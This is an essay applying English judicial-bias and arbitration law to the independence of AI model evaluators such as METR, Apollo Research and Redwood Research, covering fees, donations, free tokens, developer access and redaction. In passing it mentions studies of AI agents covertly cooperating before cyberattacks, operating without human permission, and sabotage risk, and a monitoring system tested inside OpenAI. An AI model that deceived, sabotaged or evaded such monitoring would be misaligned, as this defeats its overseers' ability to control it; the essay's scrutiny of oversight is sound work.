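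### Lord Goff's charity limit

Lord Goff would have confined this kind of interest to the executives of charities. Applied strictly, that limit would excuse a director of a commercial developer who evaluated its models but had no pay or shares from it. This would rarely matter, because such directors usually receive shares or fees, and the rule on money would then apply if the result could affect them. When it did matter, the result would be odd, because the argument from directors' duties in *Kaur* covers commercial companies too. A court would probably apply the fair-minded observer test instead, which the director would easily fail.

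Goff's limit does not protect Kolter, because he sits on the board of a charity. OpenAI's structure reverses Amnesty's, because OpenAI's charity controls the company and can appoint and remove its directors. If anything, this strengthens the link, since someone who helps control a party is more responsible for its actions than someone the party controls. Goff treated Amnesty and its two companies as one organisation, and he could have done the same with OpenAI.

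The separation between the two boards might count against that. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that within a year at least two of the charity's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board. In early September 2026 Kolter was the only such director. Christiano, who joined that month, is a non-voting observer on the company's board and seems to be the second. A charity that shares nearly all its directors with a company is hard to call a separate organisation, but Kolter has the best claim of any director to be independent of the company.

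So the limit would make disqualification depend on a developer's corporate structure. Two people could do the same job at two developers, and only the one whose employer had a charity as its parent would face the automatic rule. Corporate structure does not affect whether either of them can judge a model fairly, so evaluators who borrow from *Pinochet (No 2)* should not adopt this limit.

### The Center for AI Safety: campaigning against a developer

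In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Should an organisation that has said this still evaluate Anthropic's models?

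Hoffmann's link was to Pinochet's opponents, so on this point the Center is closer to his case than Epoch or Gray Swan is. The automatic rule applies equally to hostile and friendly interests. Its effect here depends on the question the evaluation is supposed to answer.

- A regulator asks the Center to decide whether Anthropic's safety measures are adequate. The Center has already campaigned for one answer, and nobody needs to look for a connected organisation, because the campaigner and the evaluator are the same body. The people who run it are automatically disqualified.
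- The Center sets the same biology exam for ten companies' models and publishes the marks. The campaign took no position on how much biology Anthropic's models know, so the automatic rule does not apply. An observer might still ask who chose the questions, and whether the Center would have published the marks if Anthropic had done well.

In the second case the observer would also consider how the Center treats other developers. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter the Center published in August, discussed hacking by AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic, but mostly OpenAI's. That looks more like general concern about safety than a grudge against one company.

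More than a thousand people had signed the statement by late November, and some of them may work for evaluators. Signing does not make anyone an officer of the Center, so after *Meerabux* the automatic rule would not apply to them. They could still fail the test of apparent bias if they were asked to judge Anthropic's safety as a whole. The statement, unlike the findings John Magill announced at his press conference, is not provisional. An evaluator who only thinks that advanced AI is dangerous is in a much better position, because that general opinion leaves open whether one company's safeguards work. If such opinions disqualified people, the field would lose many specialists who joined it because they were worried about AI.

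Nobody appointed the Center to test anything, so it has no role from which it could be disqualified. It can publish what it likes about Anthropic, and readers who know about the campaign can give its results less weight. Disqualification matters when someone gives the evaluator authority, as a regulator does when it requires an independent audit.

### Ties that only the observer would catch

The automatic rule applies to few of these ties. The table assumes that nobody has waived an objection and that the evaluator's pay does not depend on the result.

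| Tie | Automatic disqualification? | Apparent bias? |
|---|---|---|
| A director of the charity that controls a developer tests that developer's model | Probably | Yes |
| The same director tests a rival's model | No | Probably |
| His colleagues test the developer's model without him | Probably not | Depends on his influence over them |
| The developer commissioned and owns the test | No | Probably, if the evaluator ranks the developer against its rivals |
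| The head of a campaign against a developer decides whether it is safe | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who only signed the campaign's statement decides the same question | No | Probably |
| The evaluator and the developer share a funder | Probably not | Depends on how much the evaluator needs the money |

A shared funder is still the hardest case to classify, and OpenAI's charity could soon provide an example. One of its grant programmes covers resilience to AI, and Not For Private Gain notes that Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs it. Suppose the charity gives an evaluator of OpenAI's models $2 million a year. The automatic rule probably does not apply, because the evaluator does not help to run the charity and the grant is the same whatever the tests show.

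The observer would look at the evaluator's accounts. An evaluator with an income of $40 million could lose the grant without much difficulty, but one with an income of $2.5 million could not survive for long without the charity, which has about $190 billion at stake in the company whose models the evaluator tests. Even if the charity had never complained, the evaluator's staff would know that a damaging report might lose them the grant when it comes up for renewal.

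## Halliburton v Chubb and Apollo Research: assessors paid by a party

A fee gives an evaluator a reason to keep the developer happy, even though it looks more respectable than a grant because the developer gets a service in return. Arbitrators are a better guide here than judges, because the state pays judges and no litigant can stop their salaries. Arbitrators are private judges whom the parties to a dispute choose and pay, and English courts have had to decide when that money is a problem.

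The rule from *Dimes* also applies to arbitrators, so an arbiter's railway stock was enough to undo the award in *Sellar*. But courts cannot treat every fee as a disqualifying interest, or nobody could work as a paid arbitrator.

### Three arbitrations about one oil rig

The leading case is *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), decided by the UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the country's highest court. It arose from the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton had been helping to plug the well. Halliburton paid about $1.1 billion to settle claims against it, then claimed on its insurance policy with Chubb. Chubb refused to pay, arguing in part that the settlement was unreasonable.

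Under the policy, three arbitrators in London would decide any dispute. Each side chose one, but those two could not agree on a chairman, so in June 2015 the High Court appointed Kenneth Rokison, a senior barrister whom Chubb had proposed. Halliburton objected, partly because insurers kept appointing the same retired judges and barristers. Rokison had disclosed that Chubb had appointed him before and that he was sitting in two other cases involving Chubb.

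In December 2015 Chubb appointed him again, to hear a claim by Transocean over the same disaster. He told Transocean about the Halliburton case but did not tell Halliburton about his new appointment. In August 2016 he accepted a third appointment, in Transocean's claim against another insurer. Halliburton found out in November 2016.

Halliburton complained that Rokison had taken paid work from Chubb while he was judging the dispute between the two companies. It also complained that Chubb could watch him react to evidence and arguments in the Transocean case that might come up again in Halliburton's case, while Halliburton did not know the Transocean case existed.

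Rokison replied that it had not occurred to him that he needed to disclose the new appointments. He offered to consider resigning from the Transocean cases if they went beyond a preliminary question about the wording of the policy. He was also willing to leave Halliburton's case if both sides agreed on a replacement, but Chubb opposed his resignation because of the delay and expense.

Halliburton asked the High Court to remove him. It lost there, and again in the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court. Meanwhile, the arbitrators decided in Chubb's favour. William Park, the law professor Halliburton had chosen, signed the award but recorded his "profound disquiet about the arbitration's fairness". Halliburton's own conduct was imperfect too, because it had appointed Park in three arbitrations about the disaster without formally disclosing this.

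### Why Rokison breached his duty but kept his place

The Supreme Court held that arbitrators have a legal duty to disclose anything that might reasonably lead the fair-minded observer to see a real possibility of bias, and that Rokison had breached this duty. Chubb was the only party common to both cases, and when Rokison accepted the Transocean appointment, nobody could be sure how far the cases would overlap.

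The arbitrator's failure to disclose did not decide whether the court should remove him, because the court judged disclosure and bias at different dates. It judged his duty to tell Halliburton by the circumstances in December 2015, but judged removal by those at the hearing in January 2017, since the Arbitration Act 1996 allows removal only if grounds for justifiable doubt "exist". Lord Hodge, who gave the leading judgment, thought an observer in December 2015 might well have seen a real possibility of bias.

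By January 2017 there was less reason to suspect bias. Rokison had explained his oversight, and Halliburton accepted that the explanation was honest. The law on disclosure had been unclear. The Transocean cases were likely to end on the preliminary question, as they later did, so Chubb would gain no advantage from them. Rokison had also shown no ill will towards Halliburton, despite its lawyers' robust letters.

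Rokison was a little lucky, because much of this reassurance came from events after his mistake. An evaluator cannot count on that, because people may act on its report the day it comes out, and a good explanation a year later will not help them.

Lord Hodge answered the objection about money briefly, saying that if Rokison's fee for the Transocean case were a disqualifying benefit, every party-appointed arbitrator would have one. This argument is convincing for arbitration, where both sides have agreed to a system of paid arbitrators.

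Lord Hodge was more concerned about future fees. Many arbitrators depend on arbitration for their livelihood, he observed, and so have a financial interest in further appointments. This may make them reluctant to annoy the parties, for example by managing a case too firmly. Stanley (2018), in *Halliburton Company v Chubb Bermuda Insurance Ltd*, describes a similar worry among policyholders that arbitrators known as "frequent flyers" come to depend on one insurer for repeat business and tend to favour it. Lord Hodge's answer was frank disclosure. He did not suggest that hope of more work automatically disqualifies anyone, and Halliburton had not argued that Rokison had a stake in the outcome.

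### W v M (2016): fees that the arbitrator did not know about

Sometimes the money goes to an arbitrator's firm. In the High Court case *W Limited v M SDN BHD* (2016), the sole arbitrator in a dispute over a project in Iraq was David Haigh, a Canadian lawyer and a partner in a medium-sized law firm. A few months after his appointment, the parent company of one of the parties bought a company that was a client of Haigh's firm. The firm kept advising that client and earned substantial fees from it.

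Haigh did none of this work and did not know about it. His firm's conflict-checking system had missed the link, apparently because of how the firm had named the takeover in its records. He had disclosed other, less important connections when the system found them. He worked almost as a sole practitioner, with his own pay arrangements, and had stopped attending partners' meetings.

The judge decided "without hesitation" that an observer would see no real possibility of bias. Fees that Haigh did not know about could not have led him to favour a party. The same reasoning applied in *Locabail*, where the deputy judge was not disqualified because he did not know of his firm's connection with Mrs Emmanuel's husband.

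The losing party had relied mainly on guidelines from the International Bar Association. These list conflicts so serious that the parties cannot waive them, and since 2014 the list has included regular, lucrative work by the arbitrator's firm for a party or any company in the same group. Haigh's case fitted that description exactly. The judge, who was not bound by the guidelines, thought such work should not be on the list, because the rule applied whether or not the arbitrator knew about the work and whether or not it could realistically affect him. The judge also thought the guidelines were inconsistent, since they allowed the parties to waive a conflict when an arbitrator's close relative had a significant financial interest in the result.

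The judge's criticism is a useful warning to anyone who writes rules for evaluators. If a large consultancy tested a developer's model in one office while another office advised the developer's subsidiary on tax, a blanket ban would exclude testers who had never heard of the tax work. The decision is less useful to a specialist evaluator, because everyone in an organisation with 20 employees knows who the biggest client is.

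### The duty to disclose since 2025

The Supreme Court left open whether arbitrators must look for conflicts as well as disclose those they know about. Parliament partly answered this in the *Arbitration Act 2025*. Anyone a party approaches about an appointment must disclose circumstances that might reasonably give rise to justifiable doubts about his impartiality, and the duty continues after he accepts. The Act treats him as aware of anything he "ought reasonably to be aware" of.

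Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse for failing to disclose. If Haigh's case came up today, a court might hold that he should have known about the client, because the takeover was widely publicised and many of his colleagues must have known about the work. He might still keep his place, because an arbitrator who breaches the duty through ignorance has been careless, but the fees cannot have influenced him.

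The Act also made the duty mandatory. In *Halliburton*, Lord Hodge had said that the parties could agree to limit what an arbitrator must disclose. They can no longer agree to dispense with the duty, though they can still accept a conflict once they know about it.

### Cofely (2016): a quarter of an arbitrator's income

Two weeks before its judgment in Haigh's case, the High Court considered an arbitrator who earned a lot from cases involving one firm, in *Cofely Limited v. Anthony Bingham et al* (2016). Cofely, a construction company, had hired Knowles, a firm of claims consultants, to pursue claims over an energy contract at London's Olympic Park. The two companies fell out over Knowles' success fee, and Anthony Bingham became the arbitrator at Knowles' request.

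Cofely later asked Bingham what proportion of his income came from cases in which Knowles was a party or represented one. Bingham called a hearing and demanded to know why it mattered. He asked Cofely's barrister to suppose the figure was 18% or 25%, then asked "So what?" several times and declined to give the figure.

When he eventually gave it, he had earned about 25% of his income over three years (£284,593.75 of £1,146,939) from those cases, which made up 25 of his 137 appointments. An independent body had usually made the appointment, but Knowles had found ways to influence it. Knowles asked for someone who was both a barrister and a quantity surveyor, and at one of the appointing bodies only five of 109 candidates were both practising barristers and surveyors. In 16 of the 25 cases, Knowles had also asked the body to exclude other people.

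Keating Chambers' *Cofely Ltd v Anthony Bingham and Knowles Ltd* (2016) records that the court removed Bingham for apparent bias. It is hard to say how much the 25% contributed. According to Quershi in the New Law Journal, the court relied on all the factors together, including Bingham's hostility at the hearing and his unapologetic witness statement. In its summary of earlier cases, the High Court said that repeated appointments matter particularly when they raise questions of "material financial dependence", but it did not set a percentage.

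A developer could use Knowles' method without asking anyone to be lenient. It need only require its evaluator to have experience with a certain kind of model, a certain security clearance and a certain testing method, and perhaps only one organisation will qualify. Because AI evaluation is a small field, a developer might also set requirements that only one organisation meets by accident.

### Apollo Research's rules and its argument for charging

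Some evaluators have begun to publish their own rules about money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) gives part of the internal policy of the group that specialises in deception by AI systems. As of November 2025, Apollo applied these rules:

- It generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market rate.
- It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome.
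- Outside its evaluation contracts, it takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
- Anyone considered to have a financial interest in an organisation must stand down from evaluating it.

Apollo also refuses work that would misrepresent its research. It argues that evaluators should be paid because it wants evaluation to become more like larger, established industries, where assessors charge for their work. It accepts that other arrangements may become promising later.

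Another argument for a market rate, which Apollo does not make, is that an evaluator charging the going rate has less to lose if the developer leaves. If a developer pays $1 million for work worth $400,000, the other $600,000 is in effect a gift, and the evaluator could not replace it by selling the same hours to someone else. But a going rate is hard to establish when there are few buyers and sellers, and when a lost buyer may be impossible to replace.

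The ban on grants and investments stops a developer from paying a modest fee for the evaluation and adding a large donation for something else. But its wording covers only grants from the developer itself, so it would not cover one from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. Apollo would presumably refuse such a grant if it were testing OpenAI's models, but it would be better for Apollo to say so.

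Apollo is stricter about staff shareholdings than Brundage and colleagues, because it makes no exception for junior staff or scarce experts. But its rule covers only interests in the organisation under evaluation, so an employee with shares in a rival developer could still take part.

Apollo's published rules do not limit the share of its income that may come from one developer, or commit it to publishing that share. Apollo may have an internal limit, since it describes only some details of its policy. The share of income that comes from one party, which Cofely had to press for, matters more than the size of any single fee.

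### A fixed fee, a contingent fee and hope of renewal

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $500,000 in advance to test a model. Under the *Locabail* test, the question is whether the outcome could realistically and directly affect a judge's interest. This fee does not disqualify the evaluator, because nothing in the report can change what the evaluator has earned.

Even a fixed fee gives the evaluator a financial interest in pleasing the developer if the money is owed only when the developer "accepts" the report. The developer can then withhold $500,000 from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, perhaps by complaining about the method. It would be safer to make the fee due on delivery and have a third party settle any dispute about quality.

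Now suppose the developer pays $300,000 in advance and promises another $200,000 if the evaluator finds the model safe enough to release. English law would treat this contingent fee like Lord Cottenham's shares and automatically disqualify the evaluator, however honest its staff are. Knowles could properly agree a success fee with Cofely because a claims consultant, unlike an assessor, is supposed to want his client to win.

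A contingent fee can also reward an evaluator for finding faults. A developer might pay an evaluator $5,000 for each way they find to get round a model's safeguards. This would break Apollo's rule, and under English law it would disqualify the evaluator from deciding whether the safeguards were adequate. But it is a sensible way to pay people to look for faults, since the developer can repeat each attack to check that it works. The conflict arises only if the same people then judge how serious the faults are.

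An evaluator's hope that its contract will be renewed is harder to classify. A harsh report may lose it the next contract, but only if the developer decides to hire someone else. That extra step probably makes the interest too indirect for automatic disqualification, so an English court would consider apparent bias instead. *Halliburton* and *Cofely* support this approach.

### A worked example: $1 million from one developer

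Suppose an evaluator earns $5 million a year, $1 million of it from one developer. The developer has a 10% chance of not renewing the contract if the evaluator publishes a mild report on its new model, and a 40% chance if the report is harsh. Publishing the harsh report therefore adds 30% of $1 million, or $300,000, to the evaluator's expected loss.

The evaluator will lose either nothing or the whole $1 million, not $300,000. Its 20 employees cost $250,000 each, so the contract pays for four of them, as everyone in the office can work out.

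The real cost could be lower, because the four employees might find other paying work, and a reputation for toughness might attract regulators or insurers. It could also be higher. If the developer would otherwise have stayed for three years, the expected loss is closer to $900,000. The 30 points are an assumption, and evaluators probably don't know their own figures.

The English rule is awkward here because it can treat a smaller interest more strictly than a larger one. Alice, the evaluator with 100 Anthropic shares, stood to lose only $600 but would probably face automatic disqualification. The organisation in this example could lose far more, but its disqualification would depend only on what an observer thought. The $200,000 bonus would also lead to automatic disqualification, although it is worth less than the hope of renewal.

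The defence of the rule is that shares and bonuses are easy to check. A statement shows the size of a holding and a contract sets out the terms of a bonus, whereas the value of goodwill depends on guesses about what a client will do. That is a good reason to keep the automatic rule narrow, but goodwill is no less of a temptation for being hard to value. An evaluator that is not automatically disqualified should not take this as proof that it has no conflict of interest.

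### Limits on dependence in financial auditing

Regulators of company auditors deal with this temptation by limiting how much a firm may earn from one client. In Britain, the Financial Reporting Council's ethical standard bars a firm from auditing a listed company if fees from that company will regularly exceed 10% of the firm's annual fee income. For unlisted companies the limit is 15%. The international code of ethics for accountants sets a 15% limit for listed companies and other public interest entities. A firm that exceeds this limit two years running must consider an outside review of its work, and after five years it must normally give up the client.

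The evaluator in the example gets 20% of its income from one developer, so it would exceed both limits. Without shrinking that contract, it would have to increase its total income to about $6.7 million to get down to 15%, or to $10 million to get down to 10%.

Few AI evaluators could meet these limits if developers' fees were their only income. An evaluator funded this way would need at least seven clients to keep each below 15% of its income, and ten to keep each at 10%. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models. If four of them each supplied 15%, the evaluator would still have to find 40% elsewhere, probably from philanthropy or governments.

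A percentage shows how much losing a client would hurt the evaluator, but not how likely a harsh report is to cause that loss. The evaluator can reduce that risk through the contract, for example by agreeing a three-year term that the developer cannot end over a finding it dislikes. In the table, such a term is assumed to cut the extra risk from 30 points to 10.

| Evaluator's position | Developer's share of income | Extra risk from a harsh report | Expected loss |
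|---|---|---|---|
| Income of $5 million, contract renewed every year | 20% | 30 points | $300,000 |
| Income of $10 million, same contract | 10% | 30 points | $300,000 |
| Income of $5 million, three-year contract | 20% | 10 points | $100,000 |

Doubling the evaluator's income brings it within the strictest limit but leaves the expected loss unchanged. A larger organisation can bear that loss more easily, which is the purpose of the limit. The three-year contract does more to reduce the temptation itself, at least until the final year, when the evaluator will start thinking about renewal.

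The limits may also be too generous for AI. The law requires large companies to have an auditor, so a company that dismisses one must hire another. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI developers take part in evaluations voluntarily and have a lot of power over the terms, while in other fields compulsory audits, standard contracts and regulators relieve some of the pressure. A developer that dislikes its evaluator can often do without one. A limit of 15% might be a reasonable start, with any evaluator above it publishing the figure and having an outsider review its report.

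### One paying client, and nobody on the other side

Lord Hodge quoted a professor of arbitration who, when he represents a client, looks for an arbitrator who will favour that client as much as possible while showing "the minimum appearance of bias". The other side can protect itself by choosing an arbitrator who favours it instead. Halliburton and Chubb each chose one, and each had lawyers ready to complain about the chairman. A developer may look for an evaluator in the same way as the professor, but usually nobody appoints a second evaluator to represent the people whom the model might harm.

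An architect on a building site is in some ways a closer comparison. The employer pays him, yet under many contracts he also certifies how much the builder has earned. A column in the trade magazine Building quotes Lord Hoffmann as saying, a few months before his own impartiality was questioned in Pinochet, that such an architect is "a professional man but can hardly be called independent". Hoffmann therefore would not readily assume that a builder had agreed to be bound by the architect's decisions. The system can work because the builder has money at stake and can challenge a certificate that is too low. But if an evaluator is too lenient with a model, the person who would want to challenge the report may not know that it is wrong.

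Evaluators might reply that everyone in their field knows developers pay for tests. Arbitrators in the shipping and grain trades make a similar argument. They come from small pools of specialists and often sit in related cases, and the Supreme Court accepted that they need not disclose this when everyone involved knows and accepts the custom. It refused to make the same allowance for the insurance arbitration in *Halliburton*, because insurers use that kind of arbitration repeatedly, while a policyholder may use it only once and cannot be expected to know how it works. Members of the public who rely on an AI evaluation are in the policyholder's position, or a worse one, since they did not choose the evaluator and have no contract with it.

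For the same reason, evaluators cannot simply copy the duty in the Arbitration Act. An arbitrator tells both parties about his links to either of them, and the party who did not know can object. An evaluator's fee is already known to the developer but not to the readers of the report, so the evaluator has to disclose it to the readers.

Confidentiality need not prevent this. Lord Hodge held that Rokison did not need anyone's express consent to tell Halliburton that Chubb wanted to appoint him in another case about the same disaster, because Chubb had implicitly consented by seeking to appoint him. Disclosing details of the evidence would have required permission from both sides. An evaluator could draw a similar line by getting the developer's consent in the original contract. It could then state on the first page of its report what share of its income comes from the developer and when the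 contract comes up for renewal, and keep the details of the model confidential.

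## METR: an evaluator that takes no fee but needs developers' cooperation

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) takes no payment for its evaluations, unlike Apollo Research, which charges developers for the same kind of work. METR therefore can't be accused of writing a mild report to keep a fee. But it relies on developers to show it unreleased models and internal documents, and they can refuse.

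### What METR accepts and refuses

Most of METR's income comes from donations. The supporters it names include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the UK AI Security Institute and various individuals. METR's *Updates* page lists about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI.

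METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies. Its *Why donate?* page also rules out gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. METR was once open to gifts from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule makes sense, because an employee who owns shares in a developer has much the same interest in a mild report as the company. The short public wording does not mention former employees or outside investors, who may own as many shares.

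METR's donors may also have preferences, since many of them presumably worry about AI and might be disappointed to hear that a model was harmless. Grants that do not depend on the result would not trigger the automatic rule. METR also has a good answer to anyone who suspects it of alarmism, because in its May 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report it agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research.

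METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in the relevant assessment, so the disclosure reaches the people who rely on the report.

In its 2026 account of its confidentiality rules, METR warns staff against forecasting on public prediction markets about subjects on which they may have inside knowledge. METR's concern is secrecy, but a bet for real money would also be a clear pecuniary interest, and an evaluator who had bet on a model's score could decide whether he won.

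### What developers could withhold or review

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot exercise run by METR on the risk that AI agents inside the companies might start operating without human permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, as well as information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.

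The public version, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, came out in May. No company had a right to veto it, but the companies had other ways to influence it:

- Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could leave the exercise for any reason, and METR would not announce that it had left.
- A company could remove or anonymise non-public information about itself. METR told readers about these changes only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
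- Each company received a draft a week before the planned publication date. METR made minor edits in response to comments, either to correct the text or to add information.

The last of these is fairly harmless. English judges also let the parties' lawyers point out slips in draft judgments, though the draft goes to both sides.

The right to leave unannounced is more serious. Suppose five companies had joined, and one had left after METR found its safeguards the weakest. The published report would have looked the same as if only four had taken part, and the industry would have seemed safer than it was. METR has not suggested that this happened, but those terms would have prevented it from saying so.

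METR wrote that its work relies on strong relationships with companies, and that this had affected the design of the exercise, including the right to leave, and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It said it had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and had tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It still stood by its conclusions.

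Any careful author drops claims he cannot defend, but it matters whether METR would also have dropped a flattering claim of the same quality. That is unclear, because METR mentioned dropping only unflattering ones.

Developers have had more control over METR's reports on individual models. In June 2026, a month after the report that no company could veto, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had also reviewed METR's report on GPT-5 the year before. Lucas Sato of METR listed what METR had removed from that report: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background to an interim report that METR had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected the conclusions, which may well be true, but readers cannot check.

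A developer can also influence a report through the scope of the work. OpenAI says it lets outside teams apply their own methods, but for GPT-5 it coordinated assessments across chosen areas of risk, such as offensive hacking and deception, and supplied early versions of the model. An evaluator can test only the version it receives, even if it is entirely free to choose its methods.

### Free tokens

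Tokens are the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers charge customers by the token. METR receives free tokens from several developers and describes the amount as significant. The free tokens are a pecuniary benefit because METR would otherwise have to pay for them.

METR needs some of these tokens to test the developers' own models. Those tokens are more like documents that a litigant supplies to the court than a gift, because METR gains only the ability to run the test. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money.

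The benefit METR gets from developers' tokens is probably too indirect for automatic disqualification under *Locabail*. A harsh report would not affect tokens METR has already used. It might lead a developer to stop supplying more, but that would take a separate decision by the developer, as with renewing a contract. If a developer promised extra tokens in return for a favourable result, the tokens would amount to a contingent fee, and the automatic rule would apply.

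A fair-minded observer would want to know how much the tokens were worth. Suppose an evaluator receives $18 million a year in donations, and one developer also gives it tokens that would cost $2 million to buy. The evaluator uses $200,000 worth to test that developer's models and the rest for its own research. If the developer ended the whole arrangement, the evaluator would have to find $1.8 million, equal to a tenth of its donations, or do less research.

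If a harsh report made that 30 percentage points more likely, as in the earlier example of an evaluator with a $1 million contract, the expected loss would be $540,000, compared with $300,000 in that example. An evaluator that refuses fees can therefore have more money at stake than one that accepts them.

The observer would still worry less about tokens than about fees, because an evaluator with enough donations could buy its own tokens for any model on sale. With $71 million in recent commitments, METR probably has enough. It could remove most of the doubt by publishing the value of the tokens it receives from each developer, or by paying for those it uses in its own research.

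### Access to unreleased models

Money cannot replace the access that developers give METR. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning and answers to some of METR's questions. No other organisation could have supplied these.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* page lists 15 reports on individual models or groups of models, going back to 2023. METR wrote 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR says it occasionally evaluates other models after release without the developer's involvement, but it cannot do so before release.

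Access is not a pecuniary interest, since nobody at METR makes money by reading a model's reasoning. Losing access might eventually cost METR money, because donors presumably value METR partly for what developers show it. But a developer would first have to withdraw access, and donors would then have to become less willing to give, so the financial effect is even less direct than that of losing free tokens.

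The rule in *Pinochet (No 2)* does not fit METR either. Nothing public suggests that the people who run METR also help to run a developer. METR needs a developer's permission to do its work, but that does not mean they share a cause. METR wants to find out how dangerous the model is, while the developer usually wants to release it.

The observer test is less favourable to METR. Usually the observer has to guess whether a tie might have influenced the decision-maker, but METR has said that its relationships influenced some of its choices. Because that admission is against METR's own interest, it is much better evidence than an assurance like Magill's.

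METR admitted to being accommodating about the companies' right to leave, redactions and unflattering details, but not to changing a measurement or a conclusion. An observer could easily see a real possibility that METR had given the companies too much control over what the public learned. He would have less reason to doubt its test results, although he might point out that accurate results can mislead if the worst ones are missing.

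The pressure is strongest during an assessment. A company that can withdraw at any time can threaten to do so over one paragraph, and METR would then have to choose between keeping that paragraph and publishing everything else it hoped to say about the company. METR could take this threat into account even if the company never voiced it.

### Goodwill and the next invitation

METR has an interest in being invited to do the next assessment, much as the arbitrators Lord Hodge described in *Halliburton* have an interest in their next appointment. Unlike an arbitrator, METR would earn no fee, so its interest is less financial and no more direct. The automatic rule therefore does not apply. The observer would ask whether METR holds back criticism in order to be invited again, and there is evidence on both sides.

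METR's May 2026 review of a report by Anthropic is the best evidence that needing developers' cooperation does not soften its judgments. In the section under review, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research and development. METR said that the evidence in the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had surveyed people about their use of the model, and METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said that on this evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed only because other evidence, including its own test results, had appeared since the model's release.

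Anthropic planned to revise its report, so METR also wrote an updated review. METR published both reviews, although an evaluator anxious to please would have published only the updated one. It told readers to rely on the original, which covered the report as Anthropic had first submitted it.

METR does not seem to have lost much goodwill over the review, since in October and November it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. This is encouraging, but METR had accepted Anthropic's main conclusion in May. Nobody knows whether a developer would be as tolerant of a finding that its most valuable model should not be released.

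Beth Barnes, METR's founder and chief executive, criticised the whole industry in the same month. *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) quotes her as saying that AI developers were probably not secure enough to stop adversaries from stealing dangerous models, and that a "reasonable" civilisation would proceed much more slowly. She named no company, so none had a particular reason to retaliate. She also said that METR was struggling to run all the evaluations that companies and governments requested. That should give METR some bargaining power, since a developer that drops it may find few qualified evaluators with time to take its place.

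METR's reluctance to compare companies weighs on the other side. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, the group that joined METR on its visit to OpenAI, describes the Frontier Risk Report as deliberately very hard to use for comparisons. He sees why, since a developer is less willing to share secrets with an assessor who may rank it below its rivals. But the company with the weakest safeguards benefits most from the lack of a ranking, and a regulator or customer might want to know which company that is. An observer would see a real possibility that METR's need for goodwill had led it to treat that company more kindly in the report than the company deserved.

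### Would evaluators be better off without access?

METR could avoid these pressures by working only from public information, but it would then know much less. It could still test released models, though it would have to take a company's word for how the company used its most capable models internally.

Guessing at what a company hasn't disclosed also causes problems. Shlegeris says that AI Lab Watch, a project that scores developers on safety, gave Google a poor mark for security because the company had disclosed little about it, and that some people at Google DeepMind then thought the project less credible. An assessor who assumes the worst gives companies a reason to disclose more, but when that assumption is wrong, the people who know the facts will notice. If the assessor makes a best guess instead, a company with bad security can benefit from keeping quiet.

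Access also lets an evaluator check what a company leaves out. In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR compared the public version with the full one, which an outsider who had seen only the public version could not have done. It considered the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, whether they were material, and whether they fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's.

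These are good reasons to accept access, but they do not justify every condition on it. METR needed the companies' models and documents to write the Frontier Risk Report. It could still have insisted on naming any company that left, although some might then have refused to join. METR says future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

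Redwood claims to be less exposed to this pressure. A reader compared safety assessors to Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, which the reader said kept quiet because the client was too big to lose. Shlegeris replied that Redwood was mostly not in that position because it does not depend much on official relationships with developers. Losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

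This is Redwood's own account of itself, but it is more useful than a general assurance of integrity because outsiders can look at how much of Redwood's work requires a developer's permission. Some of it does. In October 2026, METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing a monitoring system inside OpenAI. If Redwood had enough other research to do, a developer could end such a project without threatening the organisation. An observer would then see less reason for Redwood to soften its findings, although staff who enjoyed the project might still hope for another.

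Shlegeris also separates assessments by whether their conclusions depend on private facts that the report does not state. He says METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report depends on such facts, while Redwood's review of how OpenAI had trained its models' reasoning does not. When a report states the facts it relies on, readers can examine the argument themselves, so the assessor's independence matters less, though readers still have to trust whoever supplied the facts.

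He argues that the organisation that produces the facts need not also analyse them, mainly because the two tasks require different skills. Separating them would also help with conflicts of interest. METR could run tests inside a developer and publish the results, and a group that does not need access could decide how worrying they were. Redactions would still be a problem, because the second group would see only what the developer had allowed METR to publish.

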